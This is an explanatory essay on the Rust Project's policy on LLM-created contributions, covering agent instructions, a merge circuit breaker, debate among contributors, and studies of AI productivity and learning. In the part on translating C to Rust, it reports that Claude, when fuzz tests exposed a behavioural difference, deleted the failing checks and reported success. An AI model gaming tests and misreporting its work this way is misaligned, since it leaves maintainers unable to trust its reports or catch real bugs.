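Her agent may still add a test that shows the failure if she has named a reviewer. It must then leave the test in place, explain that the affected code is sensitive, and stop without planning a fix. It should also direct her to #llm-mentoring. She can ask separately for explanations of the trait system or for possible solutions, then write her own fix from scratch. The policy still lets newcomers work on the trait system by hand.

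An experienced compiler developer could use the exception for members and submit LLM-created code for the same bug. An agent that followed the repository's instructions would still refuse to write it, because those instructions make no exception for members. The instructions are allowed to be stricter than the rules for people, but not to create new obligations for people or permit anything the policy forbids.

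### How the circuit breaker works

The Rust Project added a circuit breaker in case LLM-created pull requests, even ones that meet the conditions, become so common that people who avoid LLMs feel out of place. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window are LLM-created, the project stops merging new LLM-created ones for at least ten days, and for longer if their share is still not below half. Contributors may still merge handwritten changes. The six weeks match Rust's release cycle, and the ten days match the wait in a final comment period. The ten-day minimum keeps the rule from switching on and off every few days and gives the teams time to discuss whether to change the policy.

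Suppose the project merges 10 handwritten and 11 LLM-created pull requests a day. Over 42 days that makes 420 handwritten and 462 LLM-created merges, so the LLM share is 52.4% and the breaker trips. Each day of the pause removes 11 LLM-created merges from the window and adds none, while the handwritten total stays at 420. After four days 418 LLM-created merges remain, a share of 49.9%, but the pause lasts ten days because that is the minimum.

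With *H* handwritten and *L* LLM-created merges a day, the share falls below half after *d* days without LLM merges, where *d* is the first whole number that satisfies

*L* × (42 − *d*) < 42 × *H*

If LLM-created merges rise to 20 a day while handwritten ones stay at 10, the LLM-created share over a full window is 66.7%. After a 21-day pause the share is exactly half, but it must be below half, so recovery takes 22 days. With 10 handwritten merges a day, the pause lasts only the ten-day minimum if there were no more than 13 LLM-created merges a day before it.

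The policy strongly suggests automating the breaker, which would then trip before a whole window had filled at that rate. This would not necessarily shorten the pause. If LLM-created merges jumped from none to 20 a day, they would outnumber the 420 handwritten ones on day 22. The earliest would not leave the window until day 43, and their share would fall below half on day 44, again after a pause of 22 days.

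Work that piles up during a pause could trip the breaker again. In the example with 11 LLM-created merges a day, the window contains 352 of them when the ten-day pause ends. If authors have kept working at the same rate, another 110 are waiting to be merged. Merging more than 68 of these at once would push the share back above half. The policy has no rule for which to merge first.

### How the policy can change or end

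Fixing a typo in the policy needs only an ordinary approval. To add or remove a rule, all five teams must go through the major change process described earlier, which means ten approvals if nobody counts for two teams. The compiler guide has no special requirements for changes, so the project can revise much of its practical advice fairly easily, including the advice on `E-easy` issues and on what to write in a disclosure, as long as the result does not conflict with the policy.

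The five teams can dissolve the policy through another final comment period, and the Leadership Council can act on evidence of active harm. The adopted text also provides that if the project creates a committee to set LLM policy, the committee's policy will take precedence, so it could override the current one without a further vote by those teams. The Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026), published in mid-July, describes a proposal for such a committee by a project member called oli. It would have four or five members with differing views on LLMs, and every contributor should feel comfortable approaching at least one of them. The Council would delegate to them the power to write and edit an LLM policy for the whole project. Project members were still discussing the proposal at the time.

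## What practical arguments were made for keeping AI-generated code out?

Some Rust contributors would keep AI-generated code out of the compiler even if it worked and reviewers had plenty of time. Most of them gave their reasons in the February document that Matsakis summarised. Many also object to LLMs on moral grounds, but their practical arguments do not depend on those objections.

### Code without people who understand it

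Nicholas Nethercote of the compiler team based his argument on an essay by the computer scientist Peter Naur. Nethercote argued that a program exists both as source code and as mental models in its programmers' heads, and that the models matter at least as much as the code. He said that building and maintaining these models is hard and is an enormous part of programming. If an LLM does that work, he argued, the project gets the code without the models, and people with poor models make poor changes. He concluded that the more LLM output goes directly into Rust, the worse Rust will become.

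Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, calls this knowledge a theory, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows how each part relates to the task the program helps with, why that part is the way it is, and how best to fit in an unforeseen change. Naur thought that nobody could write this knowledge down in full, because choosing a good change requires seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he believed that rules cannot capture such resemblances.

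One of his examples is a compiler that group A had written for one language and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group A gave group B the annotated source code, extensive design documents and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, because it had overlooked facilities that the documents discussed at length. Group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

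Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if people keep running it. New programmers can keep it alive only by working closely with those who already understand it. Nethercote therefore rejected the slogan "Judge the code, not the coder", arguing that an open-source project also needs people with a shared commitment and understanding of what the program does and why.

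Nadrieril, another compiler team member, applied the same idea to a single pull request. Merging one normally gives the project working code and helps form a group of people who come back, learn, share knowledge and develop similar tastes. An LLM-generated pull request supplies only the code, and whatever the LLM learned while writing it is lost.

Naur's evidence is thin, because he describes only two cases, which he knew from experience or from people involved, and makes no controlled comparison. Group B's programmers had no LLM, yet they proposed bad patches because they did not understand the compiler, so writing code by hand does not guarantee understanding. A person could also come to understand generated code by studying it until they could defend every line. *Holding A Theory*, a commentary on the essay by codepoetics, stresses that Naur places the theory in programmers' minds and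 not in the program. On that reading, the code's origin is at most a clue to whether somebody understands it, which is what matters.

TC made a similar reply in February. He wanted every contributor, with or without AI, to take responsibility for every line of a contribution and have "a detailed personal theory about why it's correct". The Rust Project now suggests that reviewers check this by asking an author to reproduce the bug, explain the change in their own words, identify unusual cases, or justify the tests. A person with a theory in Naur's sense could do all of these.

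Nethercote doubted that many authors would supervise an LLM closely enough. He wrote that this approach is fine for "a senior developer with iron discipline", but that few people fit that description and vigilance fades. Jieyou Xu found it hard to form a mental model of code that somebody or something else had written.

An experiment with programming students gives this worry some support. According to *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI help averaged 0.89 on a coding assessment, and those without it averaged 0.69. Immediately afterwards, 22 of the 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used it. The AI group also scored lower on the retention quiz as a whole, both then and when tested later. But on one task, the students without AI spent an average of 11.4 minutes and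 the AI group 5.9, so part of the difference may come from time spent with the code. A contributor who used the saved time to study the generated code might remember more.

The adopted policy reflects Nethercote's concern but not his conclusion. The Rust Project forbids uses of LLMs that risk losing "our shared social and technical understanding of the project", but its experiment lets people submit generated code. Nelson writes that the project needs a mental model of its code as well as code that does the right thing. Nelson cites as an influence Isaac Asimov's story *Profession*, in which people learn their trades from tapes.

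### How well people can check generated code

If authors may generate code as long as they understand it, much depends on how well people check it. The contributor epage argued that ordinary code review is the wrong way to do this. Review keeps colleagues informed, spreads good practice and lets others notice what the author overlooked, but it is poor at catching small mistakes. Generated code has to be checked for those mistakes, and its author becomes a reviewer too. Because many people already find reviewing draining, epage expected them to approve changes without really reading them, or to burn out.

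lcnr had experienced the problem as an author. While lcnr was working on the search graph, a part of the compiler's trait-solving code, an editor's AI completion proposed comments that were wrong but seemed reasonable. lcnr used some of them without noticing. In another case, an LLM that lcnr had asked to convert the results of a crater run into a table left out some of the packages.

These are two anecdotes, but lcnr knew the code well, so inexperience does not easily explain the first. It also concerns comments, which the compiler ignores and tests do not check, so only a human reader can catch mistakes in them. The adopted policy bans LLM-written comments of any substance. More broadly, lcnr did not want to endorse generating code unless the model was good enough, or the problem simple enough, that thorough review was unnecessary.

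Nadrieril called the idea that people will thoroughly review LLM output "a sweet lie". Nadrieril found reviewing code more tiring and less enjoyable than writing it, except for boilerplate (the repetitive code that a task requires). Nadrieril said reviewing was worse with an LLM because nothing could be taken on trust, and doubted that anyone would do it properly every time.

Boxy complained that generated descriptions misrepresent their authors. Generated code can mislead reviewers in a similar way, because they try to work out an author's intentions from what is on the page. If a pull request includes a check that seems unnecessary, a reviewer may spend time looking for the case the author had in mind, when there may never have been one. Boxy concluded only that readers should know when they are reading LLM output, not that the project should ban LLMs.

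Other contributors reported that careful review worked for them. Turbo87 always reviews and polishes an agent's output before submitting it, and marcoieni personally reviews all code before merging it. rami3l gave an example from rustup, the tool that installs Rust. In mid-2025 an LLM did more than 80% of the work of moving rustup's tests to a new format, and rami3l reviewed the results by hand. rami3l had already designed the format and converted some of the tests, which gave the LLM examples to follow. Before LLMs, Cargo had needed a crowd of volunteers for a similar migration.

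The rustup case is good evidence for using LLMs to make repetitive changes, where a reviewer can compare each result with an example and with the old version. It provides little evidence about code in which each line involves a new decision, which is the kind that worried epage and lcnr. oli-obk, who belongs to the compiler, types and moderation teams, objected even to generating boilerplate. oli-obk argued that people who write boilerplate by hand notice the effort, and may discover that Rust can already derive the code automatically or that somebody should remove the need for it, whereas people who use an LLM never find this out and the boilerplate spreads.

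### Mistakes that the usual checks miss

An AI agent does well on ordinary Rust partly because the compiler quickly reports errors in its code, and the agent can then try again. scottmcm pointed out that this feedback is missing in the parts of the compiler that transform programs. A mistake there can cause a miscompilation, in which the compiler turns a correct program into an incorrect one. scottmcm did not trust AI in these areas without another way to check its work.

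Suppose a contributor wants the compiler to replace every division by two with a shift, written `>>`, which moves a number's binary digits one place to the right. Processors can usually shift faster than they divide. The results often agree, but not always:

```
 7 / 2 =  3        7 >> 1 =  3
-4 / 2 = -2       -4 >> 1 = -2
-3 / 2 = -1       -3 >> 1 = -2
```

Rust's division rounds towards zero, while the shift rounds down, so they give different results for negative odd numbers. The author should restrict this replacement to types that cannot hold negative numbers. If the author forgets, the compiler's own code still passes the type checker, because a division and a shift both produce an integer of the right type. The new compiler runs without crashing, but programs compiled with it calculate −3 / 2 as −2 instead of −1.

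The mistake can also corrupt memory. Suppose a program ensures that `x` is never below −1. Then `x / 2` is never negative, because −1 / 2 rounds to 0, so it can safely index a list in an `unsafe` block that skips the usual bounds check. After the faulty optimization, the result for −1 is −1 instead of 0, and the program reads the memory just before the list.

Testing all 256 values of an 8-bit signed integer would catch this error, because 64 of them give the wrong answer. Real optimizations are harder to test because they can depend on interactions among many operations. scottmcm also complained that AI-written tests often look exhaustive because there are so many of them but miss the one interesting case. In this example, forty tests with positive numbers would not reveal the error. The adopted policy sets a higher standard for tests, but that helps only if someone thinks to test a value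 like −3.

TC's answer was formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. He wrote in February that models are good at turning questions into a form that an automatic solver can check, and at writing proofs for tools such as Lean. A solver searching for a value where `x / 2` and `x >> 1` differ would find one immediately. TC added that a person must verify the question itself. If somebody had wrongly specified that Rust's division rounds down, the solver would find no difference and the faulty change would pass.

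TC's and scottmcm's views on this point are closer than they first appear. scottmcm's distrust was to last until Rust had a tool like Alive2, which checks whether optimizations in LLVM, the compiler toolkit Rust uses to produce machine code, preserve a program's behaviour. The argument therefore supports keeping generated code out of certain parts of the compiler until better checks exist, but hardly applies to a tool like linkchecker. The Rust Project drew a related distinction in the policy's pull request, noting that the standard for correctness is much higher in the compiler than in Clippy.

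scottmcm also argued that if the companies selling AI agents really believed their models understood delicate safety rules, they would keep writing C++ and have AI check it instead of using Rust. That is a weaker point. A company could trust its models and still prefer Rust, since a type checker is cheap to run and gives the models useful feedback.

Experience with early-2026 models may be a poor guide to later ones, and TC and Nethercote disagreed even about the best models of that time. Nethercote spent part of February reviewing Rust code from the latest models. He found it reasonable line by line but strange as a whole, with inconsistent style and odd ordering, and would not have approved it. Better models would weaken his complaint about quality, scottmcm's distrust and lcnr's doubts about review, but not Nethercote's other worry, that people stop building mental models.

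### Whether newcomers would still become experts

Ralf Jung, who works on Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust programs, thought LLMs could be great tools for experts. But people become experts by working through problems, so those who rely on LLMs too much and too early may never become experts, and the project would lose future reviewers.

Nethercote's version of the argument is about `E-easy` issues, which are practice tasks for beginners. If an LLM fixes one, the project gains a small fix but a beginner loses a chance to learn. This argument holds even if the generated fix is perfect, but it covers only a small set of issues, which the project can protect without banning generated code elsewhere.

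Established programmers also worried about their own skills. After using GitHub's Copilot for about three months, blyxyas of the Clippy team reported reviewing more slowly and being less clear-headed when fixing bugs, though this is one person's impression with nothing to compare it to.

oli-obk appealed to research. In oli-obk's words, "the science again and again" shows that AI either costs programmers time or hinders their learning, while they believe that they worked faster or learned well. oli-obk linked to videos and online posts in support. Randomized trials offer a better test, and they bear out only part of the claim.

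The evidence for lost time comes largely from a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial. METR also found, as oli-obk said, that developers' own estimates of their speed were unreliable.

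METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks. METR therefore thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but cannot say how much. It published these results on 24 February, so oli-obk may not have seen them.

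Survey respondents are more optimistic. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong earlier estimates had been.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies published up to 2025. AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations overall and by 0.73 in laboratory experiments, but by only 0.01 in open-source projects, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results give the Rust project little reason to expect large time savings, though they don't support a general claim that AI wastes time.

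Maier and colleagues found ten studies of learning with AI, covering 1,069 students. Students who could use AI in the exam did much better, by 0.76. When nobody could use it, the difference was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. On average, then, learning with AI neither clearly helped nor harmed students once they had to work alone.

A trial of working programmers found clearer harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks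 significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
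| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who scored well may have been more curious or more capable. But the people who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as those without AI, which fits the Rust policy's preference for using LLMs to answer questions over using them to create. The five people in the last two rows fit it less well, because they generated code and scored at least as well as the group without AI. For them, asking for explanations may have mattered more than whether they wrote the code themselves.

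The trial supports Jung more than it supports oli-obk. People in the AI group learned less on average, but they also rated their own learning lower than the others did, so they did not have the illusion that oli-obk described. The participants had programmed for years, as have many newcomers to the Rust compiler, but a quiz straight after a half-hour exercise cannot show who will become an expert. None of these trials followed open-source newcomers long enough to show whether they became reviewers.

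Progress in AI may make the learning problem worse. Shen and Tamkin suspect that composing questions for the chatbot, which took participants up to 11 minutes, helped them learn. The researchers expect a larger loss of learning with agents and code completion, which require less thought from the user. A model that could be trusted with optimizations would ease scottmcm's worry, but it would also give beginners less reason to learn how optimizations work.

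## What arguments were made for letting contributors use AI to write code?

Supporters of AI-written code thought that a skilled programmer could get good code out of an LLM, and that a project that refused it would lose useful work and future contributors. None of them wanted reviewers to accept careless work. Most of them made these arguments in February 2026, several months before engineers used AI to produce some very large Rust programs.

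### Work that people would not otherwise have done

Niko Matsakis wrote that using AI makes him feel "empowered". He said he could take on just about any problem because the AI helps him work through it and does some of the drudgery. Web page layout and GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for a repository, used to stop him completely. He also made retcon, which uses an AI agent to reorganise the recorded history of a program's changes, and said such tools had been basically impossible before. Several times he threw away the AI's code and started over, though often he could not have written the second version without the first.

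TC thought that models had become fit for serious work only in the two or three months before February. Until then, finding and fixing a model's errors usually took him longer than doing the task himself, and its confident tone could fool him. He wrote that earlier models had produced garbage whatever he gave them, but that bad results from the best new models came from bad instructions. The user still had to structure the problem, choose what information to give the model and check the result. marcoieni noticed the same jump and dated it to Codex 5.2 and Opus 4.5.

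TC suspected that people who had not worked hard with the best models over those months were judging from outdated experience. That explains only some of the disagreement, since blyxyas had used Opus 4.5 extensively and thought it fell short of a programmer's skills, and Nethercote was also complaining about the latest models. Nadrieril did not want to collaborate with LLMs on the compiler, but conceded that they had become "quite good at writing Rust code lately" and enjoyed using them for macros, where mistakes mattered less.

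kobzol and Turbo87 made narrower claims. kobzol finds that an agent does tedious programming well in the hands of a senior developer. Turbo87, who sees AI as a multiplier, uses agents for new features and bug fixes as well. Ben Kimock, of the compiler and Miri teams, had often seen bad results at his day job, where colleagues used AI as a "bad idea amplifier" to make things that looked much better than they were. These accounts are compatible, since in all of them the result depends on who is using the tool. But a reviewer who receives a stranger's pull request does not know that. oli-obk, otherwise a firm opponent, was willing to let team members use AI because they had already earned trust, and the adopted policy likewise gives members more freedom than newcomers.

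Pete LeVasseur, who helps maintain a specification of the Rust language called the FLS, described the most detailed case. The FLS defined the same terms separately in its glossary and its chapters, so it contradicted itself when somebody changed only one definition. After LeVasseur settled on a format, an AI agent gradually moved the glossary's definitions into the chapters, so that a program could generate the whole glossary from them. LeVasseur called this drudgery that the maintainers would probably never have got to.

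The migration was still unmerged in February because LeVasseur was splitting it into phases that would be easier to review. Tedious writing was no longer an obstacle because the agent had done it, but people still had to read the result. The adopted policy would not have stopped this work, since it exempts the language's documentation.

Other contributors found that AI slowed them down. Jieyou Xu needed more time to get the right code out of an AI tool, review it and fix it than to write it by hand. Kimock had tried very hard to make the tools work, with advice from serious enthusiasts, but still found them slower for new features and significantly worse than a code editor's standard commands for restructuring code. For debugging, Kimock found them rarely better than explaining the problem to a rubber duck. Claude tended to attribute bugs to race conditions, which arise when parts of a program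 run at the same time, in programs that did only one thing at a time.

Xu and Kimock were comparing AI with writing the code themselves, while Matsakis and LeVasseur were mostly comparing it with leaving the work undone. Neither the reports of slowness nor the trials of developers' speed therefore refute Matsakis and LeVasseur. Someone who knows the compiler well has little to gain from a slow assistant when working on it, but may gain a great deal in an unfamiliar area.

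Most of the successes in the February document came from tools, websites, specifications and infrastructure, so they support the case for AI in general more than the case for AI-written compiler code. oli-obk asked to hear more about successful uses on the compiler, and said that the few known examples were small tasks for which oli-obk already thought LLMs acceptable, such as finding an existing test. Much of what Matsakis valued also remains possible under the policy, which allows AI-written tools for private use. jyn514 acknowledged in the pull request that the policy bans some valid uses so that the rules stay easy to understand and moderate.

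### Contributors who already code with AI

In April, Matsakis wrote in the Rust project's review thread that one of his big fears was distancing Rust from future contributors, many of whom would be coding with LLMs. He recalled that Rust had chosen GitHub over Bugzilla, an older bug tracker, because people were already on GitHub.

Another commenter supported him with a survey in which 91% of respondents had used LLMs for work and 29% used them daily. The commenter also said that AI coding had spread from a minority of developers to almost all of them within a year at four technology companies they knew, and that two of the companies practically required it. They argued that a restrictive policy would therefore put off AI users, who were "now essentially all new programmers".

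The survey figures are accurate, but they do not support that claim. Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers* surveyed 1,963 people with programming backgrounds between January and March 2025. The 91% includes everyone who had used an LLM for work even once. Of that 91%, 51% used LLMs for coding, which is a little under half of the whole sample. Half of the respondents used an LLM for two hours a week or less. Respondents aged 18 to 24 were no more likely than older ones to have used an LLM at work, although they were more likely than those over 44 to have used GitHub Copilot.

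Use has grown since then. Respondents to *State of AI 2026*, a survey of 7,258 web developers, said AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from roughly 28% in 2025, according to the blog post *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026). beSpacific's notice of the survey, *State of Web Dev AI survey*, cautions that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. In an April 2026 poll about AI agents by the programming site Stack Overflow, reposted by traeai, 40% of developers and 38% of students reported daily use. Stack Overflow's larger annual survey is a poor measure of the latest change because its question about AI changed in the 2026 edition, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains.

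Rust programmers use AI widely too. In JetBrains' *Rust Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2026), 78% of respondents used AI coding assistants, and about a quarter said they were very likely to try coding agents within a year. JetBrains sells such tools, and about half of its respondents were still learning Rust. None of these surveys has separate figures for contributors to rust-lang/rust. Matsakis wanted the project to poll its maintainers and everyone who had opened a pull request in the past year, partly to find out whether future contributors see LLMs differently from existing ones.

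Someone else in the thread replied that most people at their company used AI a lot, but that several new employees wanted to use it little or not at all because they hoped to become senior engineers and thought it might interfere with learning. The commenter agreed that AI had become an industry standard and that policies which ignored this might not last, but disagreed that every new programmer would start out using AI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that early-career developers may turn to AI first to learn something, while experienced developers start with technical documentation. Only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone. The new employees may therefore be unusual, though beginners who use AI to learn don't necessarily want it to write compiler patches.

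The project could also lose people by welcoming AI. oli-obk guessed, from a few anecdotes about younger people, that support for AI would alienate more newcomers than opposition to it. In the review thread, one participant said that if an LLM bot reviewed their pull request, they would probably close it and never try to contribute again. Nobody has counted how many people either choice would drive away.

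Matsakis's comparison with GitHub is persuasive insofar as a project that asks people to give up their usual tools will hear from fewer of them. But after the move to GitHub, contributors still had to write the patches they posted there. Generated code changes what reviewers receive and what they can infer about its author. Because Rust is short of reviewers, it matters most whether people who code with LLMs would become reviewers, and adoption figures don't show that.

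The policy still lets some of these people contribute, since they may use an LLM to study the compiler and then write their own patch. It also tries to protect contributors who avoid AI or cannot pay for it. One of the Rust Project's stated aims is that LLMs should not become a requirement, which would make Rust "pay-to-play". TC wanted to address the cost by giving members much more access to the best models, with support from AI companies. Members could already get GitHub Copilot Pro for free. Xu wanted "less noise in the contributions that I review" rather than better models.

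### Whether resistance is pointless

Several people argued that AI was here to stay whatever the project did. Benno Lossin wrote that its adoption would be reversed only if the bubble burst and the industry discovered that AI was unsustainable. kobzol expected almost everyone to use agents eventually, "whether they want or not", but was not particularly happy about it.

Neither Lossin nor kobzol concluded that the project should welcome generated code. Lossin, who had found AI disappointing on every serious task, wanted the project to discuss AI at all levels and remain neutral. kobzol wanted it to work out how to operate now that people use LLMs, and to adopt clear rules that would let reviewers quickly reject work that wasted their time. Both treated AI's inevitability as a reason to stop ignoring the subject. Nelson likewise argued in August that the project should write its rules down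 because nobody could ignore LLMs any longer.

Nethercote accepted that resisting AI might be pointless in the wider world but rejected that argument for Rust. "We, the people are the Rust project", he wrote, and so its members could decide how it worked and what was acceptable. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that AI should be allowed because its use is common. A project can refuse a common practice, just as it can insist on a coding style that few other projects use. It is a weaker answer to the worry that people will use AI anyway and hide it, because the project would still have to enforce its decision.

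Cyborus04, a past contributor to the standard library, denied even the premise. Cyborus04 argued that AI had become common because companies pushed it relentlessly, and that a project as large as Rust could help stop it from becoming normal. fee1-dead made the milder argument that if Rust encouraged AI, some people would conclude that it could not be so bad, and if Rust discouraged it, some might stop using it. Both seem right that a well-known project can influence its own community. But survey respondents reported twice as much AI-generated code in 2026 as in 2025, and one project's rules seem unlikely to reverse that.

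apiraino suggested waiting another 8 to 12 months for the bubble to burst, then seeing what was worth endorsing. Eight months from February was October. By then engineers were using AI for larger Rust projects than anyone had described in the February document, so the wait had made the question more pressing.

Nethercote also predicted that programs would end up either more than 90% human-written or more than 90% LLM-written, with very little in between, because a project that accepts a significant amount of generated code will keep accepting more. His prediction challenges any compromise, including the experiment. The circuit breaker is the policy's main protection against such an increase, although it counts merged pull requests rather than lines of code.

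### AI as a help for reviewers

LLMs might reduce reviewers' work, even if they also create more. TC had found models to be "surprisingly strong and careful reviewers" when set up well. marcoieni proposed that an AI review each pull request first, so that the author could fix obvious problems before a person spent time on it. An AI could also do an initial sort of bug reports for a person to confirm.

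gmarcosb, a Google employee who hoped to start contributing to Rust, had seen this work in the repository for Matter, a standard for smart-home devices. LLM summaries and reviews had been quite helpful there, and gmarcosb offered to set up a similar tool for Rust that would run only when somebody asked for it. TC was keen but recommended starting with a smaller repository, such as the one for the Rust Reference, the language's manual, to build trust before anyone tried it on rust-lang/rust.

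Ralf Jung was interested in AI review even though he objected to the cost of LLMs and to the power they give a few companies. He had heard that some Linux kernel developers got good results from it using carefully written prompts specific to their project, and he thought Rust should explore it, provided that AI did not replace human review and approval and that Rust did not come to depend on an AI company to keep running. He suggested that the project might run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines.

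Xu had tried Copilot's reviews a few times, and they found only typos, which the project already catches with a simple program that uses far less energy. yaahc had often found AI summaries inaccurate and would feel obliged to read the whole discussion anyway. scottmcm argued that if an LLM could detect the real mistakes, it could have avoided making them. That does not quite follow. People regularly find mistakes in their own drafts on a second reading, and a reviewing model can have more context than the model that wrote the code, or different instructions or training. It can also check code that a person wrote.

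AI review is easier to justify than AI-written code in one way: a bot's false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a mistake in merged code can reach every Rust user. The main danger is that the bot misses a problem and a human reviewer then checks less carefully because it found nothing. One person in the review thread wanted to ban LLM reviews from rust-lang/rust, but the policy's author really wanted to keep them as a low-risk way to find out whether a bot catches real issues. Another participant proposed that reviewers run the LLM privately, discard its mistakes and describe any real problem in their own words, so that contributors wouldn't have to argue with a bot.

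The adopted policy permits both methods but makes every AI review advisory. Under a similar policy proposed for LLVM, reviewers could use AI, but it should not make the final decision on a contribution. An AI reviewer could reduce the time people spend on obvious faults, but it would help less with the decisions that Nelson considers most of the job, such as whether the project wants the change.

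TC also argued that once everyone has access to a good model, a summary that somebody else posts loses most of its value, because readers can generate an up-to-date one that answers their own questions. Although TC was among the strongest supporters of AI, this argument supports the policy's ban on posting such summaries.

### Large Rust programs written with AI in 2026

In February, Matsakis listed converting programs from other languages into Rust among the hard problems AI might help solve. The evidence at the time was mixed. About six months earlier, yaahc had tested a tool that was supposed to translate C into Rust and check the result by fuzzing, which means running both versions on many generated inputs and comparing their behavior. The tool wrote the fuzz tests but never ran them. When yaahc had Claude run them, they immediately found an input on which the two versions behaved differently.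 Claude tried several fixes, gave up, deleted the failing checks and reported success.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes a far larger conversion. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. One engineer supervising Claude ported its roughly 535,000 lines of Zig, another systems programming language, to Rust in 11 days. GitHub then rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer, who led most of the work with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line, and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

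These projects settle part of the February argument by showing that AI agents can write Rust on a scale that would have been impractical for one person. Critics can no longer credibly claim that agents are useful only for boilerplate or small scripts. The projects also support TC's view that experience with older models quickly goes out of date.

These ports are weaker evidence about using AI on the Rust compiler, because a port starts with a program that already works. Engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and treat most differences as mistakes. Somebody who adds a compiler optimization or changes the trait system often has no correct earlier version to compare against. A successful port therefore does not resolve scottmcm's objection about missing feedback.

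The Bun port was also done too fast for the kind of review Rust requires. If the new version is about as long as the old one, a person would have to read more than 48,000 lines a day to finish it in 11 days, or about 100 a minute for eight hours a day. The Rust policy would require both the author and the reviewer to understand the code, which nobody can do at that rate, so the engineer must have relied heavily on tests and on the AI itself. If the 43 compiler reviewers in Nethercote's 2024 count split a rewrite of that size equally, each would have more than 12,000 lines to read.

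A company can decide that such a risk is worth taking, pay people to monitor the result and assign someone to fix what breaks, but Rust cannot assign its volunteers this way. Kimock could imagine being productive with AI only by running many sessions at once and switching constantly between them. That might suit an engineer whose job is to supervise agents, but in rust-lang/rust each session could add another pull request to a queue that already had more than a thousand.

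## Should ethical and legal objections to AI shape the project's rules?

Some contributors object to LLMs because they believe that the companies behind the models harm other people and that anyone who uses the models shares the blame. Others worry about copyright. Neither objection depends on the quality of the code or the length of the review queue. The adopted policy acknowledges the moral objections but does not base its rules on them, and both morality and copyright were declared off topic in the pull request that produced it.

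### The moral objections

Cyborus04 wrote in the February document that companies train LLMs on stolen data, and doubted that anyone could build a comparable model from licensed data alone. If so, AI companies could fix the problem only by giving up the models people now use.

Clar Fon developed this objection in the RFC for the whole project. Publicly available code still has licence conditions, and Fon argued that companies get around them if everyone treats a model's output as unrelated to its training code. Fon called this "license laundering" and gave the example of chardet, a Python library that a developer rewrote with Claude Code. Chardet's original licence, the LGPL, requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. Fon also argued that training can be unethical even if courts decide it is legal, and that Rust's code of conduct already sets a higher standard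 than is usual in the technology industry.

AI's energy use troubled more people. tomassedovic wrote that it was increasing greenhouse gas emissions, keeping open coal plants that were due to close and leading large technology companies to retreat from their climate commitments, and called this "absolutely unjustifiable". Matsakis, who would like Rust to embrace AI, shared much of this concern and named power use as AI's chief problem, but he disagreed about what programmers should do. He did not think refusing to engage with AI would help. He wanted programmers to build more efficient tools that use smaller models, and governments to tax carbon and cap consumption.

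On 14 May, clarfonthey tightened the RFC to forbid all nontrivial use of LLMs, mainly because of news that Colossus, a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, now powered Claude Code. The RFC had already accused Colossus of polluting the air of a nearby, historically Black community with gas turbines installed without a permit. One reader, who had favoured strict rules for reputational and possibly legal reasons, found the argument about Colossus the most convincing part of the RFC. That argument is more a reason to avoid one supplier than to avoid every LLM. Clarfonthey acknowledged that there were other models but doubted that many people would switch, and thought the RFC's remaining arguments justified a broader ban anyway.

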